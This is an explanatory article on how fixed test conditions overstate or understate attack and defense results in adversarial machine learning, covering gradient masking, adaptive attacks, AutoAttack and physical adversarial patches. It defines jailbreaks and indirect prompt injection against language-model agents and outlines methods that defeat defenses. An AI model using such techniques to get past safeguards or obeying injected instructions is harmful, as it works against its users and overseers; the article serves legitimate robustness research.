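# How static test conditions inflate attack and defense results in AI security research

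## How a fixed test can overstate an attack or a defense

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defenses against those attacks. Most of its evidence comes from experiments. A researcher attacks a model many times and reports the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts or test cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. Researchers treat a high rate as a sign that the attack is dangerous, and a low rate against a protected model as evidence that the defense works.

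Every static test of an attack or defense fixes the attacks, their placement and the system's tasks. In real use, attackers change their methods and the same attack appears in many settings, so the measured attack success rate can be well above or below the real one.

### Attacks, attackers and what they know

An adversarial example is an input altered, often only slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's terminology, trace early cases to spam filters in 2004. An adversarial patch is a plainly visible pattern, confined to one region, that the attacker prints or displays in the scene. *Adversarial Patch* (2017) presented patches that make an image classifier ignore everything else in view and report a class the attacker chose. A backdoor trigger is a pattern, such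 as a square of white pixels, that the attacker plants in the training data so that the trained model gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever the pattern appears.

Language models brought two more attacks. In a jailbreak, the user gets a model to produce something its developer forbids. In a prompt injection, the user is often the victim. A third party hides instructions in content that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the instructions divert the model from the user's task. Vassilev and colleagues call this the indirect form. These attacks can do more harm when the model is an agent, meaning it can take actions with software tools. Screen-reading agents operate a computer by looking at screenshots and clicking or typing, so an injection can be part of the picture on the screen.

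A claim that a defense works means little without a threat model, which states what attackers want, what they know, what they control and what resources they have. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that without one, a defense is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. An attacker who is allowed to replace the whole image will always succeed, so a typical threat model for images limits how much each pixel can change.

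The attacker's knowledge of the model matters as much. An attacker with white-box access knows the model's internals, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access permits a very efficient search called projected gradient descent. This method calculates how a small change to each part of the input would affect the model's error, then changes the input in the direction that increases the error. If the result is too far from the original input, the method moves it back within the permitted distance. It repeats these steps many times.

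The usual rule for how much a test should let the attacker know comes from cryptography. Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should be able to fall into enemy hands without harm, which means that only the key has to stay secret. Carlini and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs's principle to machine learning by requiring a defense to hold against an attacker who knows how it works. The defender may keep a small secret if they can easily replace it after a leak and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Random numbers newly drawn for each input qualify, but a single random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can find it by subtraction. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) sets a minimum for any compelling threat model: the attacker knows the architecture and the training algorithm, and can send queries.

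### When the attacks stay the same

We write s(a, d, c) for the chance that attack a succeeds against defense d under conditions c. The conditions include where the attack appears, what surrounds it and what the system is doing at the time. For now, we keep the defense and conditions fixed and vary only the attack.

A static attack is one that somebody fixed before choosing the defense under test, and that nobody changes in response to it. A researcher with a list L of static attacks can report, at most, the best result on the list. An adaptive attacker, who changes the attack in response to the defense, can use anything the threat model permits. Since that includes everything on the list,

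max of s(a, d, c) over a in L ≤ max of s(a, d, c) over all permitted a.

A fixed list of attacks gives only a lower bound on what an attacker not limited to that list could achieve, so the defense looks at least as strong as it is, and usually stronger.

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines a model's "obscurity" to an attack as its true worst-case loss minus the loss that the attack causes. A model with high obscurity has many damaging inputs that the attack fails to find. In ordinary machine learning, the average error on a held-out sample is an unbiased estimate of the true average error, and a larger sample makes it more precise. But a weak attack gives a biased estimate of worst-case loss that makes the model look safer than it is, and running the same attack on ten times as many images will not remove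 the bias.

The gap is likely to be large when the defense is new, because existing attacks were tuned against earlier defenses. One common failure is gradient masking, in which the defense leaves the model with gradients that are useless for the search. Projected gradient descent then stalls even though the damaging inputs all still exist, and an attacker who understands the problem can recover the missing information through queries or by optimizing a different measure of error. Many language-model researchers later repeated the mistake of relying on fixed tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 defenses, most of which had originally been reported to hold attack success rates near zero.

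Even a test with an adaptive attack can overstate a defense, because it is only one attack and others might succeed where it fails. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023) also notes that poorly chosen settings understate an attack and so overstate the defense. As a simple check, Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of search steps. If the success rate rises, the original search had not finished. A mathematical proof can set an upper limit on the danger, but the available proofs generally cover only a specific set of examples.

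The way a researcher combines results from several attacks also matters. Suppose one attack breaks a model on half of the test images and another breaks it on the other half. Each scores 50%, but an attacker who can try both succeeds on every image. Carlini and colleagues therefore want researchers to take the best attack for each image before averaging. They also want researchers to report the model's accuracy when nobody is attacking it, because a system that rejects every input resists every attack but is useless. For agents, the corresponding figure is utility, the share of legitimate tasks that the system still completes with the defense in place.

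### When the conditions stay the same

Conditions can vary even when the defense stays the same. Someone building an attack often picks one condition c0, searches for the attack a0 that does best there, and then scores a0 at c0. This is a fixed-condition test, meaning that the position, surroundings or task in the test is the same as, or close to, the one the attack was built for. In use, the attack will meet other conditions too. S(a, d) is the average of s(a, d, c) over the conditions it meets in use, with common conditions weighted more heavily.

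The search raised s(a0, d, c0) as far as it could without testing a0 under any other condition, so the average S(a0, d) is usually lower than the reported score. It may be higher if c0 is unusually hard to attack, because a0 could then do better under other conditions. But if every condition is equally vulnerable to an attack built for it, S(a0, d) cannot exceed the score at c0.

An invented example shows how large the difference can be. A patch succeeds 90% of the time at the position where its maker trained it. There are nine other positions, all equally likely, and at each of them it succeeds 5% of the time. Its average is

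(0.90 + 9 × 0.05) / 10 = 0.135,

or 13.5%. A paper that tested the patch only at its trained position would report 90%.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) observed in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* that adversarial examples made by standard methods often stop working after a minor change in angle, lighting or camera noise. Even so, early patch attacks put the patch at a predetermined corner or at the object's center, implicitly assuming that position mattered little, according to *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025).

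An attack's success can also depend on what the attacker is assumed to know. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, examine a published attack on a hospital system that looks for improper access to patient records. The attacker, a member of staff, makes extra "covering" requests to disguise the one that matters. When the attacker had the full access log, the attack succeeded 77% of the time for the target request and 100% of the time for the covering requests. With part of the log, the figures were 70% and 25%. Even the partial log held far more than a doctor would see. Eykholt and colleagues calculate that 30% of a week's log is about 24,700 accesses, while a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would observe 140.

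They conclude more broadly that the field judges attacks less strictly than defenses, and they blame the habit of giving the attacker direct, unlimited access to a model cut off from the system around it. This challenges the usual reading of Kerckhoffs's principle, but not the principle itself. Assuming a fully informed attacker is a good way to find out whether a defense has a hole, but a poor way to estimate how often a hospital employee would get away with an attack, because passwords, monitoring and query limits all affect the answer. Carlini and colleagues accept that a spam filter whose attackers cannot reach the model calls for a different kind of test than the worst-case safety of a self-driving car.

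The 13.5%, though, describes one patch whose maker considered only one of ten positions, so it doesn't measure the danger from patches in general. A more careful attacker would search for the patch with the best average across positions, which would achieve the maximum of S(a, d) over all permitted attacks. This third quantity is at least as high as S(a0, d) because a0 is itself a permitted attack. Athalye and colleagues built their method, expectation over transformation, for this kind of search over many random changes of view or processing.

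To continue the invented example, suppose that a patch trained on all ten positions succeeds 60% of the time at each. It does worse than the first patch at the position where the first patch works best, but its average success rate across all ten is more than four times as high. Varying the position in the test therefore showed that the first patch was fragile, not that varying the position protects the classifier. However, Athalye and colleagues found that an attack trained to work across a wider range of conditions generally requires a larger alteration to the input, so the gain may be small where the threat model tightly limits the alteration.

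All of this assumes that the attacker cannot choose the condition. An attacker who can place the patch exactly where it works best does succeed 90% of the time, so the fixed-position test is fair in that case. An attacker who cannot choose the condition but learns it early enough to build a new attack for it does at least as well on average as the best single attack. A threat model should therefore state who controls the position and when the attacker learns it.

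### When the number of tries stays the same

Many attackers can simply try again. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, then all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

In a second invented example, an attack has a 2% chance of success per try. Over 50 independent tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. A test that allowed only one try would report 2%, which is accurate for one try but badly understates a persistent attacker's chance of success. The same arithmetic explains why random testing misses rare failures. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a system fails one time in a billion, so a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure.

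Treating repeated tries as independent is a strong assumption. Sending the same words fifty times to a model that always answers them identically amounts to one try. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of jailbreaks by repeated sampling, identifies only two sources of difference between tries: randomness in how the attacker encodes the request and randomness in the target or its defense. It recommends dividing the number of distinct responses by the number of tries. In its main experiments that ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00, so nearly every try produced a distinct response.

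The p in the formula must also be the success rate for a single request. An average of 2% across many harmful requests could mean that every request has a 2% chance, or that 2% of the requests always succeed and the rest never do. After fifty tries, the average success rate would be 64% in the first case and still 2% in the second. Real sets of requests lie somewhere in between. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) discusses experiments in which the negative logarithm of the average success rate fell as a power of the number of tries. For a single request with a constant p, the formula implies that this quantity falls exponentially, which is much faster. Using an average rate in the formula therefore tends to overstate how much repeated tries raise the success rate.

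More tries also give the scoring method more chances to be wrong. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that repeating unchanged requests had an apparent success rate of 100% when answers were checked only for refusal phrases. The rate was 50% when a language model graded the answers and 42% in an informal reading by hand. The paper also found that changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks. Even at the lower rates, repetition has a real effect, since a model that refuses a request once may still answer it later.

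### Two errors in one experiment

A test can hold five things fixed: the attack's wording (or, for an image, its pattern), its position, its surroundings, the user's task and the number of tries. Fixing the wording favors the defense, for the reason given by the first inequality. Fixing the position, surroundings or task usually favors the attack, as long as the attacker built the attack for the ones in the test. An injection written for an agent booking a hotel may look out of place to an agent repairing code, and a patch may fail once other objects stand beside it.

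A test that gives the attacker only one try per case favors the defense, but allowing unlimited tries favors the attack if the real service would block the account after ten. These tries are separate from the query budget, which is the number of tries against the target that an attacker may use while building the attack. A limit on computing time is harder to justify than a limit on tries. Nasr and colleagues do not regard a defense as secure if a cluster of ordinary processors can overcome it in 24 hours.

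A single experiment can easily contain both errors. Suppose that a researcher takes an old attack a0, puts it at its usual position c0 and tries it against a new defense. The result is s(a0, d, c0). If the attacker cannot choose the position, the figure that matters is the maximum of S(a, d), the best average that an attacker who knows the defense could reach. The reported figure differs from it by

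[s(a0, d, c0) − S(a0, d)] − [max S(a, d) − S(a0, d)].

The first bracket is the advantage the old attack gets from its familiar position. The second is the improvement the researcher gave the attacker no chance to make. The size of one does not determine the size of the other.

With the invented patches, the first bracket is 76.5 percentage points and the second is 46.5, so the test overstates the danger by 30 points. If a defense recognizes the old patch and cuts its success rate to 20% at its trained position and 5% on average, but a new patch designed around the defense still averages 60%, the brackets become 15 and 55, and the test understates the danger by 40 points. A researcher who ran only the fixed test would see the success rate fall from 90% to 20% and credit the defense with a large improvement, although a capable attacker would do as well as before.

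## Image-classifier defenses and the turn to adaptive attacks, 2017–2020

By 2017 attackers had defeated most of the methods for making image classifiers label adversarial examples correctly. Some researchers turned to detecting the altered images and refusing to classify them, which looked easier. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven recent papers and evaded every one.

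### Detectors and the attackers who ignored them

Most of the original tests had used a fixed attack. Several relied on the fast gradient sign method, a single-step attack that its inventors never meant to be strong. The attacks also tended to target only the classifier, so they did not search for images that the detector would accept.

Carlini and Wagner first tested the detectors against an attacker who was unaware of them but used a stronger attack, which improves the image over many steps. Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had believed. One of them, which read the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of the images from simple attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs. Against the stronger attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and also rejected 28% of ordinary images.

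Other detectors passed this test but failed once the attacker knew about them. One design retrained the classifier to put adversarial examples in an extra class. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of the images from the stronger attack. Carlini and Wagner then ran the same attack on the retrained classifier, looking for images it would classify as a chosen wrong digit rather than put in the extra class. They succeeded every time, and the average alteration was only about 10% larger than for an undefended classifier.

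The choice of dataset also misled researchers. One detector relied on a statistical difference between natural and altered MNIST digits. MNIST images have blank borders, and the difference came from faint marks the attacks had left there. An attacker can remove the difference by leaving the borders unchanged, and it did not exist on CIFAR-10.

The detector that came closest to withstanding attack ran the classifier repeatedly with random neurons switched off and rejected any image that got inconsistent answers. It still caught 60% of the images from the first attack Carlini and Wagner designed for it. They found that the attack failed because their measure of success varied too widely in scale for the search to follow. Their next attack looked for images that fooled many copies of the network at once, each with different random neurons switched off, and it worked 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10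 the alterations had to be about five times larger than before, though people still could not see them. If Carlini and Wagner had stopped after the first attempt, they could have truthfully reported that the detector caught most of the images from an adaptive attack.

### Three ways to hide a gradient

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defenses accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations. All nine claimed to resist white-box attackers but offered no mathematical proof. Seven owed their apparent strength to a form of gradient masking that the researchers named obfuscated gradients, in which the defense's own design makes the gradients useless.

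"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" sorts obfuscated gradients into three forms. One form, shattered gradients, are missing or wrong, usually because the defense includes a step whose output jumps suddenly. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each color value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A tiny change in color usually leaves the row unchanged and occasionally flips a digit, so the attacker has no slope to follow.

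To get around this, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used the fact that computing a gradient takes two passes through the network. The forward pass runs the image through to an answer, and the backward pass works out how much each pixel contributed. They kept the real defense in the forward pass and put a smooth approximation of it in the backward pass, a technique they named backward pass differentiable approximation. Many defenses clean up an image with a function g that returns something close to the original, so g(x) ≈ x. For these the attacker can pretend on the backward pass that g does nothing:

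gradient of f(g(x)) ≈ gradient of f, taken at the point g(x).

The resulting directions are slightly wrong, and the search may need more steps, but the errors matter little over many steps. Thermometer encoding had a reported accuracy of 50% under attack on CIFAR-10, and the new attack reduced it to 0%.

Stochastic gradients come from defenses that make random choices each time they run. A gradient computed for one random draw may point the wrong way for the next. Attackers therefore average the gradient over many draws, a method called expectation over transformation.

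Vanishing and exploding gradients occur when a defense repeatedly feeds its output back into itself, for instance in a loop that makes the image more natural before classifying it. The gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control over such a long chain of calculations. The attacker can avoid computing the gradient through the loop, g, by a change of variable. They write the image as x = h(z), where h produces only images that the loop leaves unchanged, so g(h(z)) = h(z), and then search over z.

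The smooth-approximation trick can also work here. It cut the accuracy of PixelDefend, a defense that moves images toward those to which a generative model assigns high probability, from a reported 46% to 9%. It succeeded only 45% of the time against Defense-GAN, a similar defense tested on MNIST. In theory the attacker could do better, because a perfect version of Defense-GAN's loop would leave some damaging images unchanged, but the actual loop was imperfect and altered them. Overall, the attacks partly defeated Defense-GAN and completely defeated the other six defenses with obfuscated gradients. In each case the attackers stayed within the threat model that the defense's designers had set.

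### Randomizing the input

Researchers who designed randomized defenses often considered an attacker who knew about the randomness. One defense in the 2018 group resized each image to a random size and padded it by a random amount before classifying it. Its designers tried an attack on a small, fixed collection of these random patterns, which left accuracy at 32.8% on ImageNet, a large set of photographs. They dismissed an attack over many more patterns as computationally impossible.

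*Obfuscated Gradients* found that the designers' attack had overfit to its fixed collection of patterns, while the defense's behavior varied. An attack that drew new patterns at every step and averaged over them reduced accuracy to 0.0%, even though an attack counted as successful only if the classifier got the image wrong ten times out of ten.

Another defense randomly switched off neurons inside the network. Its designers had tested it with a single step along a single random gradient. An attack that averaged ten gradients at each step reduced its accuracy to 0%.

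Randomness made attacks harder in some cases, as the fivefold larger alterations in 2017 show. Finding adversarial examples took more computation, but randomness usually did not eliminate them.

### Adversarial training

Two of the nine defenses did not rely on obfuscated gradients, and both were forms of adversarial training. In this method the designer attacks the model while training it and teaches it the correct labels for the altered images. The version by Aleksander Madry and colleagues looks for network weights θ that solve

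min over θ of the average of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y; θ) ].

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, and δ is the alteration, which may change each color value by at most ε. The inner maximum is an attack, which the trainer approximates with projected gradient descent. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the altered images that the attack finds. The trainer reruns the attack as the weights change, so the model never trains on a fixed set of adversarial examples.

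On CIFAR-10, this model kept 47% accuracy when attacks could change each color value by about 8 steps out of 255. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner could not invalidate its designers' claims. The designers had already tested for a hidden gradient and found none.

Adversarial training requires a strong attack to train against. Thermometer encoding's designers also combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy. But they trained against an attack that handled the encoding poorly, so the model learned to resist only that attack. The smooth-approximation attack cut its accuracy to 30%, lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

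The published results contained clues to the problem. Adversarial examples the designers had made on a different model lowered the accuracy of the combined defense to 67%, while their attack with full access left it at 80%. The attack with full access should have done at least as well, because the attacker knew more. *Obfuscated Gradients* lists other signs of the same problem: a one-step attack that beats a many-step attack, random guessing that succeeds where a gradient-based attack fails, and an attack that succeeds less than 100% of the time even when the attacker may change the image without limit.

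### The 2019 guidelines

The following year Carlini and colleagues turned these lessons into a checklist for people who build or review defenses. They recommended plotting the attack success rate against the size of the permitted alteration and making sure the curve eventually reaches 100%. They also recommended trying gradient-free attacks and attacks made on a similar substitute model, and investigating if either beats the white-box attack. For randomized defenses, they advised averaging over the randomness and checking that the attack works when the random choices are fixed. The failure of the usual gradient-free attacks is poor evidence that a randomized defense is robust, because those attacks did badly against randomized models in general.

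The guidelines bluntly reject testing a defense only against attackers who don't know it exists. Carlini and Wagner had included such an attacker in a 2017 paper to show that some detectors failed even then, but other researchers cited the paper to justify testing only that case. By 2019 Carlini and Wagner regretted not having ruled this out. The guidelines also require attackers to stay within the defense's stated threat model. Showing that larger alterations break a defense may be useful, but it doesn't refute a claim to resist smaller ones.

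Carlini and colleagues worried that people would treat passing the checklist as proof that a defense works. They wrote that a useless defense could satisfy every item, and that some of the strongest known defenses, including Madry's, did not. The first item on the list is a warning not to follow it mindlessly.

### Why "we tested adaptively" was not enough

Researchers increasingly followed the advice to test defenses against adaptive attacks, which are designed for the defense being tested. Almost no defense in the 2017 sample had faced such an attack, but a third in the 2018 sample and nearly all by 2020 had. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all thirteen defenses they examined from leading conferences without needing new techniques, even though almost all had come with adaptive tests.

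They chose the thirteen defenses to illustrate different ideas, so the failure of all thirteen does not show how often published defenses fail in general. But they did not choose them by result, and they reported every one they chose. The defenses' developers replied in twelve of the thirteen cases and confirmed the findings.

Some designers tested their defenses with an attack that had broken an earlier one, but didn't adapt it enough. ME-Net randomly deletes many of an image's pixels and reconstructs the picture from what remains. Its designers used the smooth-approximation trick from 2018 and restarted the attack many times to cope with the randomness. But each restart still followed gradients from single random draws, and restarting doesn't replace averaging over several draws at each step. Tramèr and colleagues reproduced the attack against the version of ME-Net with adversarial training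 and measured the defense's accuracy at 50%. When they averaged 40 gradients at each step, accuracy fell to 32%, lower than the same network achieves with adversarial training alone.

A subtler mistake was to give the attack the wrong objective. One defense trained a separate detector for each class and rejected an image if the detector for its predicted class did not accept it. Tramèr and colleagues thought the designers had done everything right and expected the defense to hold. However, the designers' attack tried to raise the detector scores for wrong classes in general, although an attacker needs to satisfy only the detector for the class the classifier predicts. The attack could change the image only slightly, and it used part of that change on detectors that didn't matter. Tramèr and colleagues targeted one wrong class at a time and kept the best result, which cut accuracy from 30%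 to 11%.

Overly complex attacks also caused trouble. One detector's designers had written an attack that added together four goals, which were very hard for any search to satisfy at once. Tramèr and colleagues replaced it with a much simpler attack that started from an image the classifier misclassified with high confidence, then moved it toward the original until it passed both of the detector's checks. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% with no detections.

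Another defense, k-winners-take-all, was designed to destroy the gradient. The network keeps only the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can change which values it keeps. The designers argued that this would stop gradient attacks. Their strongest black-box test used adversarial examples from a separately trained copy of the network, but such examples often fail to fool another copy, even one with the same architecture. Tramèr and colleagues instead estimated the overall slope by averaging gradients at 20,000 random points near the image. Their attack reduced accuracy from the reported 50.0% to 0.16%.

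One defense was so random that it misclassified an unaltered image 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could resubmit the same image until the defense failed.

When a defense's evaluation was called "adaptive," readers knew that the designers had tried to break their own defense, but not how well they had tried. Tramèr and colleagues recommended simple attacks because it is easier to find out why they fail. They also offered an informal rule that for any attack, somebody can build a weak defense that stops it. They concluded from this that no automated tool could test defenses comprehensively and that people would have to design the attack each time.

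### AutoAttack

Hand-designed attacks take time and skill, and reviewers cannot commission one for every submission. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) observed that even papers trying to follow the 2019 guidelines could get the evaluation wrong. It proposed AutoAttack, a package of four attacks that needs no tuning, as a minimum test for any new defense.

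Two of its attacks are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their step size automatically, which removes a setting that designers often got wrong. They start with large steps. At set checkpoints, they halve the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps increased the error or if progress has stalled, then continue from the best image found so far.

The two versions differ in how they measure error. One uses cross-entropy, the standard measure in training, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. When that probability is extremely close to 1, a computer rounds the gradient to zero and the attack has nowhere to go. A defense can cause this just by multiplying all of the model's class scores by a large number, which changes none of its decisions. The other version therefore uses a ratio:

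−(z_y − largest wrong score) / (largest score − third-largest score),

where z_y is the score of the correct class. Multiplying every score by ten leaves the ratio unchanged. AutoAttack uses a variant that aims at particular wrong classes. The choice can matter enormously: one CIFAR-10 model kept 89.48% accuracy against the cross-entropy version and 0.00% against the version with the ratio.

The third attack in the package, FAB, searches for the smallest change to an image that alters the classifier's output. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box random search that uses no gradients. AutoAttack counts an image as a success for the attacker if any of the four attacks succeeds on it.

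Croce and Hein ran the package on 49 models without random components, most of them from recent conference papers. In all but one case, accuracy under attack was lower than the designers had reported. It was lower by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and by more than 30 for eight. The exception differed by 0.03 points, and its designers had used an attack with 180 restarts that needed far more computation. Croce and Hein also ran nine tests on randomized defenses, using gradients averaged over 20 draws. Accuracy was lower than reported in all nine, and by more than 10 points in seven.

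Under AutoAttack, the accuracy of Madry's adversarially trained model fell from the reported 47.04% to 44.04%. Several later defenses with better reported results scored well below it, while the best performers were mostly refinements of the same method, some with additional training data. Adversarial training kept so much of its reported accuracy because its training loop already included a strong search for adversarial inputs, and AutoAttack was a better version of that search.

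### Can a standard test stay honest?

Once a common test was available, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) built a public leaderboard around it, so researchers could finally compare defenses under the same threat model and the same attack. By 2021 the leaderboard had more than 120 entries.

AutoAttack is itself a fixed list of attacks, so anyone building a defense can see in advance what it will face and may tune the defense to it, on purpose or by accident. Tramèr and colleagues supported this criticism with evidence from the thirteen defenses they studied. AutoAttack had been tried on four of them, and on two it only partly succeeded where their own attacks succeeded completely. It also could not handle detectors without changes.

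Croce and colleagues excluded from their leaderboard the types of defense whose robustness a standard attack was most likely to overstate: models whose gradients are generally zero, models that make random choices, and models that run an optimization loop while classifying. They invited outsiders to submit better attacks and added a column for the lowest accuracy anyone had found for each model. They also built in a warning that appears when the gradient-free Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond what the gradient attacks achieved.

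The case behind that warning was a version of k-winners-take-all whose designers had reported 52.4% accuracy. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.5%. Croce and colleagues noticed that the package's black-box attack had done much better than its white-box ones, so they ran it with 30 restarts instead of one, which lowered accuracy to 7.4%. Tramèr and colleagues, attacking a different version of the same defense by hand, had reduced accuracy to almost zero. AutoAttack showed that the original figure was badly inflated, but its own figure still overstated the defense's robustness.

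The reply is fairly convincing for adversarially trained models. The top CIFAR-10 entry in 2021 scored 66.58% under AutoAttack and 66.56% under the best known attack, though the model's own designers supplied that second attack. The reply is much weaker for a defense built on a new idea, because RobustBench either excludes the defense or depends on a volunteer to supply an attack tailored to it. An earlier site, RobustML, relied entirely on such volunteers, and too few came forward. RobustBench is best treated as a reliable ranking of one family of defenses, and AutoAttack as a minimum test for any other defense.

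*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) tried to make the choice of attacks less arbitrary by replacing AutoAttack's hand-picked combination with an automatic search for good combinations of the same attacks. This improves the list, but a designer who knows the resulting combination can still tune a defense to it.

*AttackBench* (2024) instead ranked the attacks, comparing over 800 configurations under equal conditions, and found that very few stood out. *Evaluating the Evaluators*, a 2025 account of the project by Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, explains the score. The benchmark runs every attack on the same models with the same allowance of computation, and records the lowest model accuracy that any attack produces at each size of alteration. An attack scores well if its results stay close to this combined best. Since the combined best includes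 only known attacks, a perfect score does not mean the attack has found the true worst case.

Cinà and colleagues found that the self-adjusting gradient attack from AutoAttack scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one programming library and 26% in another. They attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of error measure. Two papers can therefore report using the same standard attack when their tests differ greatly in strength.

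### Where this stood in 2025 and 2026

*VanillaBench* (2026) reports that RobustBench was still the most widely used standard benchmark of its kind in July 2026, but criticizes it for listing only defended models, which hides how much ordinary accuracy they lose. This accuracy gap has narrowed in the newest models but remains substantial, especially on harder datasets.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes adversarial training as still robust in practice, but hard to scale to large models and of little help against kinds of alteration outside its training. Randomized smoothing, the main alternative with a mathematical guarantee, typically covers only alterations smaller than ones people already cannot see, and it needs a lot of extra computation. The paper concludes that no defense yet combines scalability, a mathematical guarantee and practical robustness.

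AI agents may weaken the argument that adaptive attacks can't be automated. AutoAttack runs the same procedure on every defense, whereas an agent can read a paper, inspect the code and write an attack for that specific defense. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 51 defenses in their original research code and 24 rewritten for a teaching course to be easy to analyze. One agent broke 75% of the teaching versions but only 13% of the real ones. The best agent on the real defenses broke 21%, and supplying the published attack paper, where one existed, did not help significantly.

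Messy research code caused much of the difficulty, for people as well as for the agents. The researchers started with 211 suitable papers that linked to code but could get the defenses from only 46 of them running, often because the code depended on outdated software. The agents' scores date from March 2025, and much more capable models have since replaced the ones the agents used.

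## Adversarial patches seen from one viewpoint and from many, 2017–2026

AutoAttack and earlier attacks altered image files that went straight to the model. An attacker who tampers with a road sign has less control over what the model receives, because the sign's appearance depends on the light and on the camera's distance and angle. In 2017 researchers disagreed about whether an attack would still work as those conditions changed.

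### The moving-camera objection

In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that a car would correctly recognize most adversarial stop signs because it sees each sign from many distances. Their main target was YOLO, an object detector, which finds and labels the objects in a scene, while a classifier gives one label to an entire image.

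Researchers altered photographs of stop signs one at a time, printed them on ordinary paper and photographed the printouts from 0.5 and 1.5 meters. The paper signs were small, so these distances corresponded to a few meters from a real sign. When the attack refined the alteration over many steps, the detector found 29% of the altered signs at 0.5 meters, compared with 65% of the unaltered ones. At 1.5 meters it found 27% and 28%, so the alteration made almost no difference, but the detector was already missing most of the unaltered signs at that distance, and the attack could not lower the rate much further.

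Lu and colleagues also stuck larger printed signs onto a real stop sign and drove toward it with the detector running. The detector rarely mislabeled the altered signs. In one case it mistook a sign for a sports ball in two frames and labeled it correctly in the rest. They suggested that a car could therefore protect itself by taking a running majority vote over the frames.

Greater distance did not always weaken an attack. One attack on a traffic-sign classifier worked better at 1.5 meters than at 0.5, probably because its pattern was coarser and easier to pick up from farther away. Each attack seemed to have a distance at which it worked best. Lu and colleagues asked whether anyone could build an attack that worked from most distances and angles. If not, they wrote, adversarial examples might be "a curiosity with little practical impact."

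Their experiment could not settle that question because they built every alteration from a single photograph. They measured how well attacks designed for one view work across many views. An attacker who plans for many views from the start might do much better.

### Averaging over views

Athalye and colleagues built such an attack with expectation over transformation. An ordinary targeted attack looks for an image x′, close to the original x, that gives the attacker's chosen class the highest probability. Expectation over transformation starts with a collection T of possible changes t, such as rotations, changes of brightness or camera noise, and looks for the x′ that maximizes

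average over t in T of [ log P(target class | t(x′)) − λ · distance(t(x′), t(x)) ].

The first term rewards the attack for fooling the classifier after each change. The second, weighted by λ, penalizes visible differences between the altered and original images after both undergo that change. At each step, the program draws random changes, calculates a gradient for each and follows the average.

A patch optimized for only one view can depend on an exact alignment between its pattern and the camera's pixels, which a slight rotation destroys. Averaging over many views removes most of this dependence, because changes that help in one view but hurt in others largely cancel out, leaving mainly those that help in most views.

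The method also works on solid objects. The attacker designs the color pattern on the object's surface, and t renders the object from a random position. For a fixed position, each pixel in the image is a weighted sum of surface colors plus a background value, so the attacker can compute how each surface color affects the classifier.

Athalye and colleagues altered 1,000 photographs so that a classifier would assign each one a randomly chosen wrong class. On average, the classifier chose that class in 96.4% of random views. For 200 computer-rendered 3D objects, the figure was 83.4%. The researchers then 3D-printed a turtle designed to be classified as a rifle and photographed it 100 times from different viewpoints. The classifier labeled it a rifle in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16 and labeled it a turtle in two. A printed baseball designed to be classified as an espresso was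 labeled an espresso in 59 photographs and a baseball in ten.

These results showed that an attack on a classifier can survive a change of viewpoint, but they were stronger evidence about angle than about distance. The search for the turtle's pattern included every rotation, but the longest camera distance was only 20% greater than the shortest, whereas Lu and colleagues had tripled the distance. Expectation over transformation gives no guarantee for views outside T, and if T is too varied, there may be no pattern that works across all of it.

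### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, attacked full-size road signs with printed posters and black-and-white stickers. Their search also averaged over views, but it used both artificial changes and real photographs of signs from different distances and angles, because they worried that artificial changes alone would miss some physical effects. They also penalized colors that a printer could not reproduce.

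To find effective positions for the stickers, the researchers first let the search alter the whole sign, with a penalty that favored a few concentrated changes. These changes gathered where the classifier was most vulnerable. The researchers then placed stickers there, in shapes resembling graffiti, and ran the search again to choose the final pattern.

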